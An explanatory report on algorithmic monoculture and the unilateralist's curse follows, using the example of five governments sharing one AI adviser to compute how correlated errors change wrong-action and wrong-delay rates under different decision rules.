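# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization as models of shared AI advice

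## What it means for many actors to share one adviser

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make largely the same errors. Researchers have studied it mostly in hiring and lending, where several firms may use the same software to score applicants. The same structure appears when a few powerful actors ask one AI model the same question.

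Suppose five governments have each bred a mosquito that spreads an engineered gene through the wild population. Any of them could release it, and no one could reverse the release. A safe release would end a disease, but an unsafe one would do damage across every border. Each government asks the same AI model whether the release is safe. If the model is wrong, all five get the same wrong answer, and none has a reason to object to the others' plans. Consulting five different models could avoid this shared error, but it would also create five separate chances for a model to rate a dangerous release as safe, and one release is enough to cause the damage. The same reasoning would largely apply to five companies.

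The shared adviser in this example is one AI model, or several with strongly correlated errors, that several actors consult on the same question. The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which decision-makers rely on different algorithms or judgments whose errors are at least partly independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define monoculture more strictly, as all decisions of a certain type coming from a single algorithm. For the five governments, a definition based on correlated errors makes more sense, because two models with different names and the same blind spots would give them no real second opinion.

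Monoculture may produce outcome homogenization, in which the same person or question gets the same result, often the same wrong one, from every system. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets that run on language models, credits the evidence for this to Bommasani and colleagues (2022). One suspected cause is that systems built from the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many uses) or trained on the same data will tend to fail the same people, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the component sharing hypothesis. But monoculture and homogenization can each occur without the other. Five governments might get different answers from one model because they word their question differently. Or they might consult five separately built models that all miss the same hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert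 review with government backing, takes this second possibility seriously because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

### The old worry: one shock hits everyone

The fear of monoculture comes from farming. Most of the hybrid corn seed that American farmers planted in 1970 came from plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, an inherited trait that spared seed companies the work of removing tassels by hand. Then a new race of fungus emerged that was exceptionally damaging to corn with that trait. The country lost about 16% of its crop, worth some $8 billion in current terms, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*. The article argues that the epidemic was an unlucky consequence of a real improvement in seed production, although textbooks often blame breeders for overlooking the danger of uniformity.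 The article's explanation is more worrying for shared advice, because it means that sensible people making sensible choices can end up in a monoculture. The epidemic lasted only one year and farmers could plant again the next season, but the five governments would not get another chance.

Computer security researchers borrowed the analogy. *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States the year before, exposed most of the world's computers to the same viruses at the same time. The report was published by a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance. Its argument rests on a distinction between redundancy and diversification that also applies to advice. Redundancy, meaning more copies of the same thing, protects well against random faults,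 as when a backup generator starts after the first one breaks. It does little against a flaw that all the copies share, because whatever brings down one can bring down the rest. Only diversification, meaning the use of more than one kind of machine, limits that kind of failure. Five governments that ask the same model the same question have redundancy in this sense but very little diversification.

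A shared component can do great damage without a large market share or an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

Hedden and Raghavan caution against condemning algorithmic monoculture based on a quick comparison with crops, and the mosquito case gives a specific reason for that caution. Crop losses add up field by field. A farmer who planted a different variety in 1970 kept the harvest, so variety across farms limited the national loss. A government that gets better advice than its neighbours and keeps its mosquitoes in the laboratory has no such protection, because it still suffers if a neighbour releases theirs. Where any one actor can cause the whole harm, variety of opinion may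 produce the one mistaken judgment needed to cause it.

### The newer claim: harm without any shock

Sharing a more accurate algorithm can leave its users worse off even when nothing unusual happens. The stories about corn and computers suggest a different pattern, in which everyone gains from using the best seed or system in ordinary times and occasionally suffers together when it fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, using either their own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by adopting the algorithm, yet together they hire worse people on average than if both had relied on their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

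This proves that the harm is possible, but how widely the result applies depends on its conditions. Raghavan co-wrote both papers. In the later one, Raghavan and Hedden conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. They find the loss of independent information the most persuasive objection, but do not consider it decisive.

### Judgments, errors and correlation

Testing either claim on the five governments takes a little textbook probability. All the figures in the examples below are calculated here.

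The release has a true value V, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody observes V, so a judge, whether a person or an AI model, has only an estimate equal to V plus an error. (Hedden and Raghavan describe a hiring model by Peng and Garg with the same form, in which a candidate's score is the true value plus noise.) If V is −1 and the error is +1.3, the estimate is +0.3, and a harmful release looks mildly beneficial.

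The usual assumption is that errors follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The standard deviation measures their typical size. The cumulative function Φ gives the probability that a draw from the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below a given number. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. A judge whose errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 will mistake a release worth −1 for a good one whenever the error is above +1, and the probability of that is 1 − Φ(1), or about 16%.

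Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one judgment to the next, and random error is the part that varies. Averaging reduces only the random error. Suppose 25 judges with independent random errors and no bias assess the release worth −1. The standard deviation of their average error is a fifth of a single judge's, and the chance that the average comes out positive drops from 16% to less than one in a million. If every judge is also too optimistic by 1.5, a single judge goes wrong 69% of the time, but the average goes wrong 99% of the time because it has less of the random error that sometimes cancelled the bias.

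A shared adviser blurs this distinction. A model may have no bias over thousands of questions and still be too optimistic by 1.3 about this mosquito. If the government asks it again, or four other governments ask it, they will mostly get the same 1.3 error. That error is random across many questions, but the five governments face only one question, so for them it acts like a shared bias.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two judges' errors move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). One way to picture it is to build each judge's error out of a part that both have and a part that is private:

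error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts are drawn from the standard normal distribution, so each judge's error has standard deviation 1 whatever ρ is. Here are two such judges assessing the release worth −1.

| Error correlation ρ | Each judge errs | Both err | At least one errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

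Correlation does not change how often each judge is wrong. As ρ rises, cases in which both judges are wrong become more common, and cases in which at least one is wrong become rarer.

### How few suppliers there are

At the end of 2026 a handful of companies supply most of the AI that people and firms use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the worldwide market for AI agents, according to *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the same three companies receive 95% of what businesses spend on direct access to models: 55% goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the split between the three deserves more caution than the total.

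If five actors picked their suppliers independently and in proportion to Menlo's shares, at least three would choose the same company about 78% of the time, but all five would do so only about 5% of the time (again calculated here). Governments do not choose advisers the way businesses buy software, and some would refuse a foreign model on principle. That would lead Washington and Beijing to use different models, but it would do less to diversify other governments' choices, since the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

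The same brief also has evidence on the other side. It calls the market "highly oligopolistic", but the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. Actors who want a different adviser can also download one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places of a widely used ranking on 1 September, and models with open or promised weights, which users can run on their own machines, in the next four. By early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one 177 days, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

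A group of governments could probably arrange to consult different models, with some loss of quality. Without such an arrangement, several of them would probably end up using the same one. Using different suppliers makes the advice more independent only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which market shares don't measure.

### The question, and why the hiring results may not carry over

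Two bodies of theory, developed separately, bear on whether shared advice makes a group of powerful actors more or less likely to make an irreversible mistake. One is the work on hiring. The other concerns the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful step to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone.

Several features of Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem look doubtful outside hiring, for example when governments decide whether to release a mosquito. Each firm in their model chooses from a list and always hires somebody, whereas a government can decide to do nothing. A candidate who joins one firm is no longer available to the other, so a firm that hires second from a shared ranking may have to take the next choice on it. A government that releases a mosquito second faces no such constraint. Social welfare in their model is the total true quality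 of everyone hired, so one firm's bad hire does not reduce the value of the other firm's good hire.

Markets also allow choices to change over repeated rounds. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* finds that models in freight markets overwhelmingly choose the same carriers on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then respond, and whether the agreement lasts depends on the market's institutions. A release that nobody can reverse has no later rounds in which the choice could change.

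The hiring results may still transfer, but each needs checking against a yes-or-no decision with a common outcome. In the table of two judges, correlation makes a harmful step more likely if both must approve it and less likely if one approval is enough. For the five governments, then, the effect of correlation depends a good deal on whether any of them can release the mosquito without the others' consent.

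## State who can act alone: the unilateralist's curse

Whether shared advice makes the five governments safer depends on whose approval a release needs. Under the any-one-can-act rule, a step happens if at least one actor judges it good. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The grazier Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm", and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the main source for the theory, gives this example.

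Under the unanimity rule, a step happens only if every actor judges it good, so any one of them can block it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council nearly follow this rule, because each can veto any non-procedural resolution. Under the majority rule, a step happens if more than half of the actors judge it good. The US Supreme Court works this way, since five of its nine justices can decide a case.

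The rule for who can act may differ in practice from the rule on paper. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a game-theory paper about binding agreements, points out that everyone must sign a normal treaty to create it, but any one party can leave, as the Paris Agreement allows. If the five governments signed a ban on releasing their mosquitoes, the ban might delay a release, but any one of them could still withdraw and then act alone.

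AI companies have also been able to act alone. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system, and decided on its own not to release it widely. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no government could have stopped a release at the time.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues assume N actors who all want a step to happen if and only if its true value, V\*, is positive. V\* is the same whoever takes the step. As in the earlier examples, each actor has only an estimate, V\* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x.

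If the step is harmful, V\* is negative, and the probability that a single actor mistakes it for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

The group avoids the mistake only if all N errors fall below −V\*. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

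The figures below were calculated for this report by applying the published formula to a release worth −1, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

If five governments each have about a one-in-six chance of misjudging the release, a release is more likely than not. (The paper says that the probability passes 50% "for just four agents", but its formula gives just under 50% for four.)

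An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives a short proof that P rises towards certainty as actors join. Unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the step look good, F(−V\*) is below 1, and multiplying a number below 1 by itself repeatedly brings it towards zero. Having very careful actors slows the rise in P but doesn't prevent it. If each of 100 scientists had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous experiment, there would be a 63% chance that at least one approved it. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a real case of one scientist in a hundred going ahead.

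Wrong action is less likely when the harm is larger, because a very bad release looks bad to nearly everyone. With five actors, the chance of wrong action is 84% for a release worth −0.5, 11% for one worth −2, and under 1% for one worth −3. The expected loss, which is this probability times the harm, peaks at about 0.58 for a release worth roughly −1. The low chances for very harmful releases depend on the actors judging large harms well. If their errors were three times as large, a release worth −3 would go ahead 57.8% of the time. Errors could easily be that large for a new technology with no track record.

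### Counting the actors who could really do it

N is the number of agents who have the means to act and whom nobody else can stop. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the upper atmosphere. Armstrong (2016) suggests in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that even most cities could afford to do this.

Later work on the engineering suggests that far fewer actors could act alone. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would take a hundred or more specialized aircraft. Only the United States and China could do this at scale over other countries' objections, according to *New paper*, a summary from Harvard's Salata Institute. In the model above, reducing the number of actors from twenty to two lowers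 the chance of wrong action from 97% to 29%.

The number of actors able to act alone may be smaller or larger than two. Horton and colleagues expect that how closely the two countries are aligned will strongly influence whether such a programme happens at all, which suggests that neither can entirely ignore the other. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, explores whether nonstate actors could also carry out such a programme, using many small balloons.

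Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of gene drives, the technique behind the five governments' mosquitoes. A drive passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half, so the gene can spread without a fleet of aircraft. Releasing a gene drive seems much closer than cooling the planet to a case where any one party can act alone.

### Why good motives and unbiased judgment are not enough

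All five governments in the model want the same thing and would agree if they knew V\*, so the model does not require a selfish actor. Selfish governments would add a separate problem, since a release could be good for one of them and bad for the rest.

The curse also doesn't require any government to be too optimistic on average. The errors in the model are symmetrical around zero, but the highest estimate alone decides whether the mosquitoes are released. Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. If bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Among five independent judges with errors of standard deviation 1, the most optimistic is too high by 1.16 on average (calculated here), so when the release is worth −1, the highest estimate averages +0.16. Optimism bias would raise the risk further. A pessimistic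 bias could offset the curse when there are few actors, but with enough of them somebody would still go ahead, provided that large errors remain possible.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse "the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem". Condorcet showed in 1785 that when people vote on a question with a right answer, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Extra voters help because errors in opposite directions cancel. But when each person can act alone, extra people make a mistaken action more likely, because one large error is enough to cause it and the largest error tends to grow with the size of the group.

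Condorcet's conditions are stricter than they need to be. In *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) prove a version in which voters' competence can vary, as long as the average is above 50%. Independence is harder to give up. In a note to their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues cite a result by Krishna Ladha (1992) that a certain level of correlation between votes does not make majority voting perform worse. But that result doesn't help when everybody repeats one adviser's answer, because five identical votes then contain only one judgment.

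Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say more bluntly that independence is "notoriously violated" in real votes. They prove a weaker theorem, under assumptions they consider easier to defend, that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible however large they get. Their theorem seems a better guide for the five governments than Condorcet's original, because the governments would share much of their science even if they used different AI models.

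### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse. If any one actor can block a good step, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and the group will too often do nothing. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a unanimity requirement as the same problem in reverse.

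The Security Council is a less clear example because its members have interests of their own, and they may cast vetoes for reasons that have little to do with their estimates of the common good. The United States did, however, appeal to the common good when it defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

The comparison of the three rules below assumes five actors with independent errors. A wrong action means taking a harmful step, worth −1, and a wrong delay means failing to take a good step, worth +1. The figures are this report's own calculations.

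| Decision rule | Wrong action | Wrong delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring unanimity looks attractive if a bad release would be a catastrophe and a good one merely useful, but much worse if malaria kills people during every year of delay. Majority voting does well in both cases only because these five judges err independently.

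Which row applies can depend on what counts as the step. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research because no single company or country can slow it down alone. Everyone has to agree if the step is slowing down, but one company or country is enough if the step is carrying on.

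### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's expected bias. They offer several ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is to share information. If the five governments pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of releasing a mosquito worth −1 would fall from 57.8% to 1.3% (calculated here). But governments may not know who else has a mosquito, or may be unable to discuss it safely, and people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, but few real disputes meet those conditions.

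A second remedy needs no communication. Each actor asks what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and sets a higher threshold for acting, much as a careful bidder offers less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues model true values and errors that both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, compared with 0 for a lone actor. By this report's calculation, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four actors wrongly makes a release worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, but raises the chance that all four wrongly delay a release worth +1 from 0.06% to 6.3%.

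Armstrong proved that if identical actors adopt the best strategy they can all share, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, extends this result using work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Suppose good and bad releases are equally likely beforehand, and each of the five governments gets a yes-or-no impression that is right 75% of the time. A government's choice matters only if the other four hold back. If those four are following their impressions, all four impressions must be unfavourable. One favourable impression against four unfavourable ones leaves a 3.6% chance that the release is good, so a government with a favourable impression should still hold back, even though it has heard nothing from the others.

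But every government can reason this way. If none would ever release, the others' restraint carries no information, and each government has only its own impression to go on. The solution is for each government with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, they act about 15% of the time in a group of fifteen. At that rate, a harmful step happens about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen follow their impressions and under 2% if they talk and take a majority vote (calculated here from the post's formulas).

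All of this depends on the errors being independent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the 2013 version that real actors are likely to have "non-independent information", different starting beliefs and only a rough idea of how many others there are. They say the model can include these things but would become far more complex. One commenter on the post makes the same point about its results. If four other governments held back because they asked the same AI, their restraint would count as roughly one unfavourable impression, and the 3.6% would be much too low.

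The third remedy lets one arbitrarily chosen member decide. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues describe, only the tallest person able to take the step may take it. This removes the group's bias and lowers the chance of wrong action to 15.9%, the same as for a lone actor. It offers no protection if the tallest person is wrong, and five governments seem unlikely to agree to it.

A majority vote is more practical, and in the paper's five-actor simulations it does nearly as well as knowing V\* in advance. It raises the question of who should vote. The five governments with mosquitoes are not a fair sample, because others may have considered the idea, judged it dangerous and never bred any. They also don't include most of the people a release would affect. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding any government that plans to release its mosquitoes whatever the result, since the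 other voters are giving up some of their freedom to act and it is not.

Existing institutions can also prevent unilateral action, and sometimes people create a new one in time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could settle the safety questions together, and the pause held until the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines in February 1975. National law is less useful in the mosquito case, because if each government defers to its own laws, the country with the most permissive law decides for everyone.

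### The record of people who acted alone

Much of what people now admire began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking the papers would be wrong, so a vote among those able to leak them would have kept them secret. In the 2013 version, they add Galileo and admit that the implication is embarrassing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online post, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, and argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already encourage conformity, even without philosophers arguing for it.

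"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several answers. Successful unilateral acts may be more memorable than failed ones. The vote could also include more people, and many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The paper's main answer is that the curse may have done good in the past. If people then deferred too much to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have moved them closer to the right balance. This defence is weaker where that deference has declined, as it may have in science since the Enlightenment.

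The 2013 version also suggests that all those unilateral acts may have turned out well by luck. If their results were correlated, history may amount to one large bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed, and a single success is little evidence that the bet was wise.

These replies don't remove the objection, but the examples fit the mosquito case less well than they seem to. Ellsberg and Galileo faced people who had their own reasons for wanting silence, whereas the model assumes that everyone wants the common good. Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, may have prevented a disaster by refusing to pass the warning on. His example supports letting one person block a step, but not letting one person take it.

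A commenter on the same post points out that if 90% of a population take their opinions from one guru, the guru's view will look like a broad consensus, and the independent thinkers who all disagree will look like unilateralists. A majority vote among governments that use the same AI could have the same defect.

Another worry, about power, appears only in the 2013 version. Rules that help a group act together also help bad groups. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that would fall apart if each boss followed his own judgment. Five governments with a common adviser might coordinate smoothly on something the rest of the world does not want them to do.

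### Where existing institutions are likely to fail

In a 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the argument and asks how often it matters. He argues that institutions often deal with the problem already, without anyone needing to reason well about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other researchers would not, because later trials exist to catch bad drugs. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea will probably fail, but society gains when many people try. In international affairs, long negotiations force countries to share information before anything large happens.

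Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. The mosquito release could belong to all three. There may be no later trial in which to discover the mistake, and Bostrom and colleagues also expect the curse to be worse when nobody can undo the action.

He singles out extreme risks because they leave so little data. Each actor's conclusions then depend heavily on its model of the world, so actors reach very different views, and the most optimistic may be far from the truth. Five governments that relied on one AI would probably disagree much less, which would weaken the curse even if none of them understood the mosquito any better.

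## Work out what shared errors do to a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the five governments stop judging the release separately and all act on one model's estimate. The release is still worth −1. The model's error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as each government's own error did, so the model is no more accurate than any of them. The only change is that the governments now share one error instead of having five separate ones. The figures below are new calculations unless the text names a source. Figures for wrong delays again assume a release worth +1.

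| Decision rule | Wrong action, five independent judgments | Wrong action, one shared judgment | Wrong delay, five independent judgments | Wrong delay, one shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 57.8% | 15.9% | 0.01% | 15.9% |
| Majority | 3.1% | 15.9% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 15.9% | 57.8% | 15.9% |

If the five governments share one judgment, they always vote the same way, so the decision rule makes no difference. When any one government can act alone, a shared judgment leads to nearly three-quarters fewer wrong actions than independent judgments would, but when all five must agree, it makes wrong actions about 1,600 times as likely.

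### Why the sign flips

Out of 1,000 harmful releases of this kind, each government mistakenly approves about 159 whether or not it shares an adviser, so the five governments make about 793 mistaken approvals in all. If their errors are independent, these mistakes are spread over about 578 releases, most of which only one government misjudges. With a shared adviser, all five governments misjudge the same 159 releases.

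Under the any-one-can-act rule, one government's mistake about a release is enough to do all the damage, so it is better for the five governments to make their mistakes about the same releases than about different ones. Under unanimity, a mistake does harm only if all five governments make it, and a shared adviser ensures that when one does, the others do too.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version of this for teams of AI agents that act on their beliefs about one another. Compared with independent errors, errors that tend to occur together leave the team better off if an extra wrong belief does less harm when other beliefs are already wrong, and worse off if it does more. In their example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. A task that fails when either belief is wrong (a series system, in engineering terms) fails 36% of the time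 with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. A task that fails only when both are wrong (a parallel system) fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

The mosquito release belongs with the first kind of task only if a second release would add little to the damage of the first. If each government's mosquitoes damaged a different place, the expected damage would depend on the total of 793 mistakes, and sharing an adviser would not change it. Sharing would only make bad years worse and good years more common, as with the corn blight.

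A group can also face both structures at once. Beaumaster and Schrater tested their theory in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In the version with one life, a single misreading can end the game, so they predicted in advance that shared errors would help. The prediction failed because players also cover for one another's misreadings, which works only if somebody reads the situation correctly, and the two effects cancelled out. Governments might cover for one another too. If a government about to release its mosquitoes would listen to four others telling it not to, the real rule is closer to a majority vote, and shared errors would do harm because governments misled by the same adviser would not object.

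The wrong-delay columns show the reverse pattern. Unanimity is prone to delay, and a shared adviser reduces its wrong delays from 57.8% to 15.9%. Under both unanimity and the any-one-can-act rule, sharing an adviser therefore reduces the mistake that the rule is prone to and increases the mistake that it guards against. When good and harmful releases are equally common, a shared adviser makes the overall result worse under unanimity if a wrong release is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a wrong delay. Under the any-one-can-act rule, it makes the result better unless a wrong delay is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a wrong release. Under majority rule, it makes the result worse however harmful each mistake is, since both become five times as common.

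Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compared three rules for accepting a firm's project: any one member approves it (a polyarchy), every level approves it (a hierarchy), or enough members of a committee approve it. Stricter rules accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. They found that a committee should require more than a majority when bad projects are common or costly enough and its members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. This analysis assumes that members' errors are independent. If all members followed the same adviser, they would all vote the same way, and every rule would give the same decision.

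### When errors are only partly shared

Governments that use the same AI would still have their own scientists, and two AI models would rarely make exactly the same mistakes. The formula from the opening example of two judges extends to any number of them. Each government's error is

error = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ε

where Z is the shared part and ε is each government's private part. Once Z has a value, the only randomness left is private, so the governments err independently of one another. For a release worth −1, the probability that any one of them wrongly approves is

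q(Z) = Φ((√ρ·Z − 1) / √(1−ρ))

The chance that at least one of five wrongly approves is then the average of 1 − (1 − q(Z))⁵ over all values of Z. The chance that all five do is the average of q(Z)⁵.

When ρ = 0.5 and the shared part of the error is zero, each government errs 7.9% of the time, and the chance of a wrong release under the any-one-can-act rule is 34%. That chance rises to 87% if the shared part is one standard deviation too optimistic and falls to 4% if it is one standard deviation too pessimistic. The average over the whole distribution of the shared part is 41%.

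| Error correlation ρ | Any one can act | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

At ρ = 0.5, majority voting has lost more than half of its advantage over a single judge, while the any-one-can-act rule has gained only about 40% of the possible benefit. Even at 0.8, a wrong release under that rule is almost twice as likely as with one judge, so a group would need to rely almost completely on a shared adviser to get that benefit. Unanimity keeps more of its advantage than majority voting does. At 0.5, its error rate is about 150 times what it would be with independent judges, but still only a tenth of a single judge's.

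In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use the same formula and prove the directions of change in this table. As ρ rises, a group that needs unanimity accepts more proposals, and a group that needs only one approval accepts fewer. They present both as losses, since the strict group accepts more bad proposals and the permissive group misses more good ones. But their proof for the permissive group holds for good and bad proposals alike, so it also shows that wrong releases fall. For majority voting, their proof that correlation does harm covers only values of ρ near 0, and they confirm the result for larger values numerically on 2,700 combinations of settings. They also prove that a group of fixed size behaves like a single judge under every voting rule as ρ approaches 1. The application to the unilateralist's curse and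 the percentages in the table are new here.

Li and Hai measured average correlations of about 0.6 between open models from different families and close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model, and these figures suggest which row applies.

Adding more governments would only slightly reduce the majority's chance of being wrong. Li and Hai show that when errors are correlated, even an infinite number of voters leaves the majority with a fixed chance of error, which for this release is Φ(−1/√ρ). At ρ = 0.5 that is 7.9%, compared with 10.6% for five governments. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between the votes, not between the errors behind them. An error correlation of 0.5 gives a vote correlation of about 0.28 here, so five governments are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, and adding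 more could never raise that above 3.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar effect in a real panel, where nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Adding voters can make a group's decisions less accurate when the shared evidence is less reliable than the private evidence. In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of animal groups, all members receive some of the same information. As the group grows, accuracy first rises because private errors cancel, then falls as the shared information comes to dominate the vote.

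### Blocs of users

The average correlation between judges' errors does not determine how often the group errs. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), reviewing extensions of Condorcet's theorem, notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. Suppose three of the five governments use one model and two use another, and the two models err independently. Four of the ten possible pairs of governments share all their errors and six share none, so the average correlation is 0.4. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, the chance of a wrong release under the any-one-can-act rule would be about 45%. With two blocs it is 29%, the same as for two independent judges.

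Under majority rule, the three governments that use the same model always outvote the other two, so the chance of a wrong release is 15.9%, compared with about 9% when the correlation is spread evenly. If governments chose suppliers as businesses do, one company's model would decide the vote about 78% of the time, by the earlier estimate from market shares. If the five governments were split two, two and one among three models, the chance of a wrong release would be only 6.8%, because no single model would determine a majority of the votes.

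### How bad can the shared adviser be?

Under the any-one-can-act rule, a shared adviser can be worse than each of the judges it replaces and still cause fewer wrong actions than five unbiased independent governments, as long as it overrates the release by less than 1.2 standard deviations. With a bias of exactly 1.2, it would approve this harmful release about 58% of the time, which is about as often as at least one of the five governments would approve it when judging alone.

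Random error is even easier to tolerate. An unbiased adviser approves a harmful step less than half the time, however large its errors are. Five governments that agreed to obey a single coin toss would wrongly release the mosquitoes 50% of the time, compared with 57.8% if they decided independently. The coin would also block half of all good releases, while five independent governments would almost never block one.

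The break-even bias falls as the possible harm grows, from 1.5 for a release worth −0.5 to 0.77 for one worth −2 and 0.53 for one worth −3. Independent judges seldom approve very harmful releases, so a shared adviser has less of the curse to remove and its bias matters more. The figure of 1.2 is therefore not reassuring for catastrophic releases.

Under majority rule, an unbiased adviser would match the governments' 3.1% only if its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.54, roughly half as large as theirs. A majority vote amounts to following the middle estimate of the five, and the middle of five independent estimates has about that standard deviation, so the break-even point hardly changes with the size of the harm. To match the rate of wrong actions under a unanimity rule, the adviser's errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.27.

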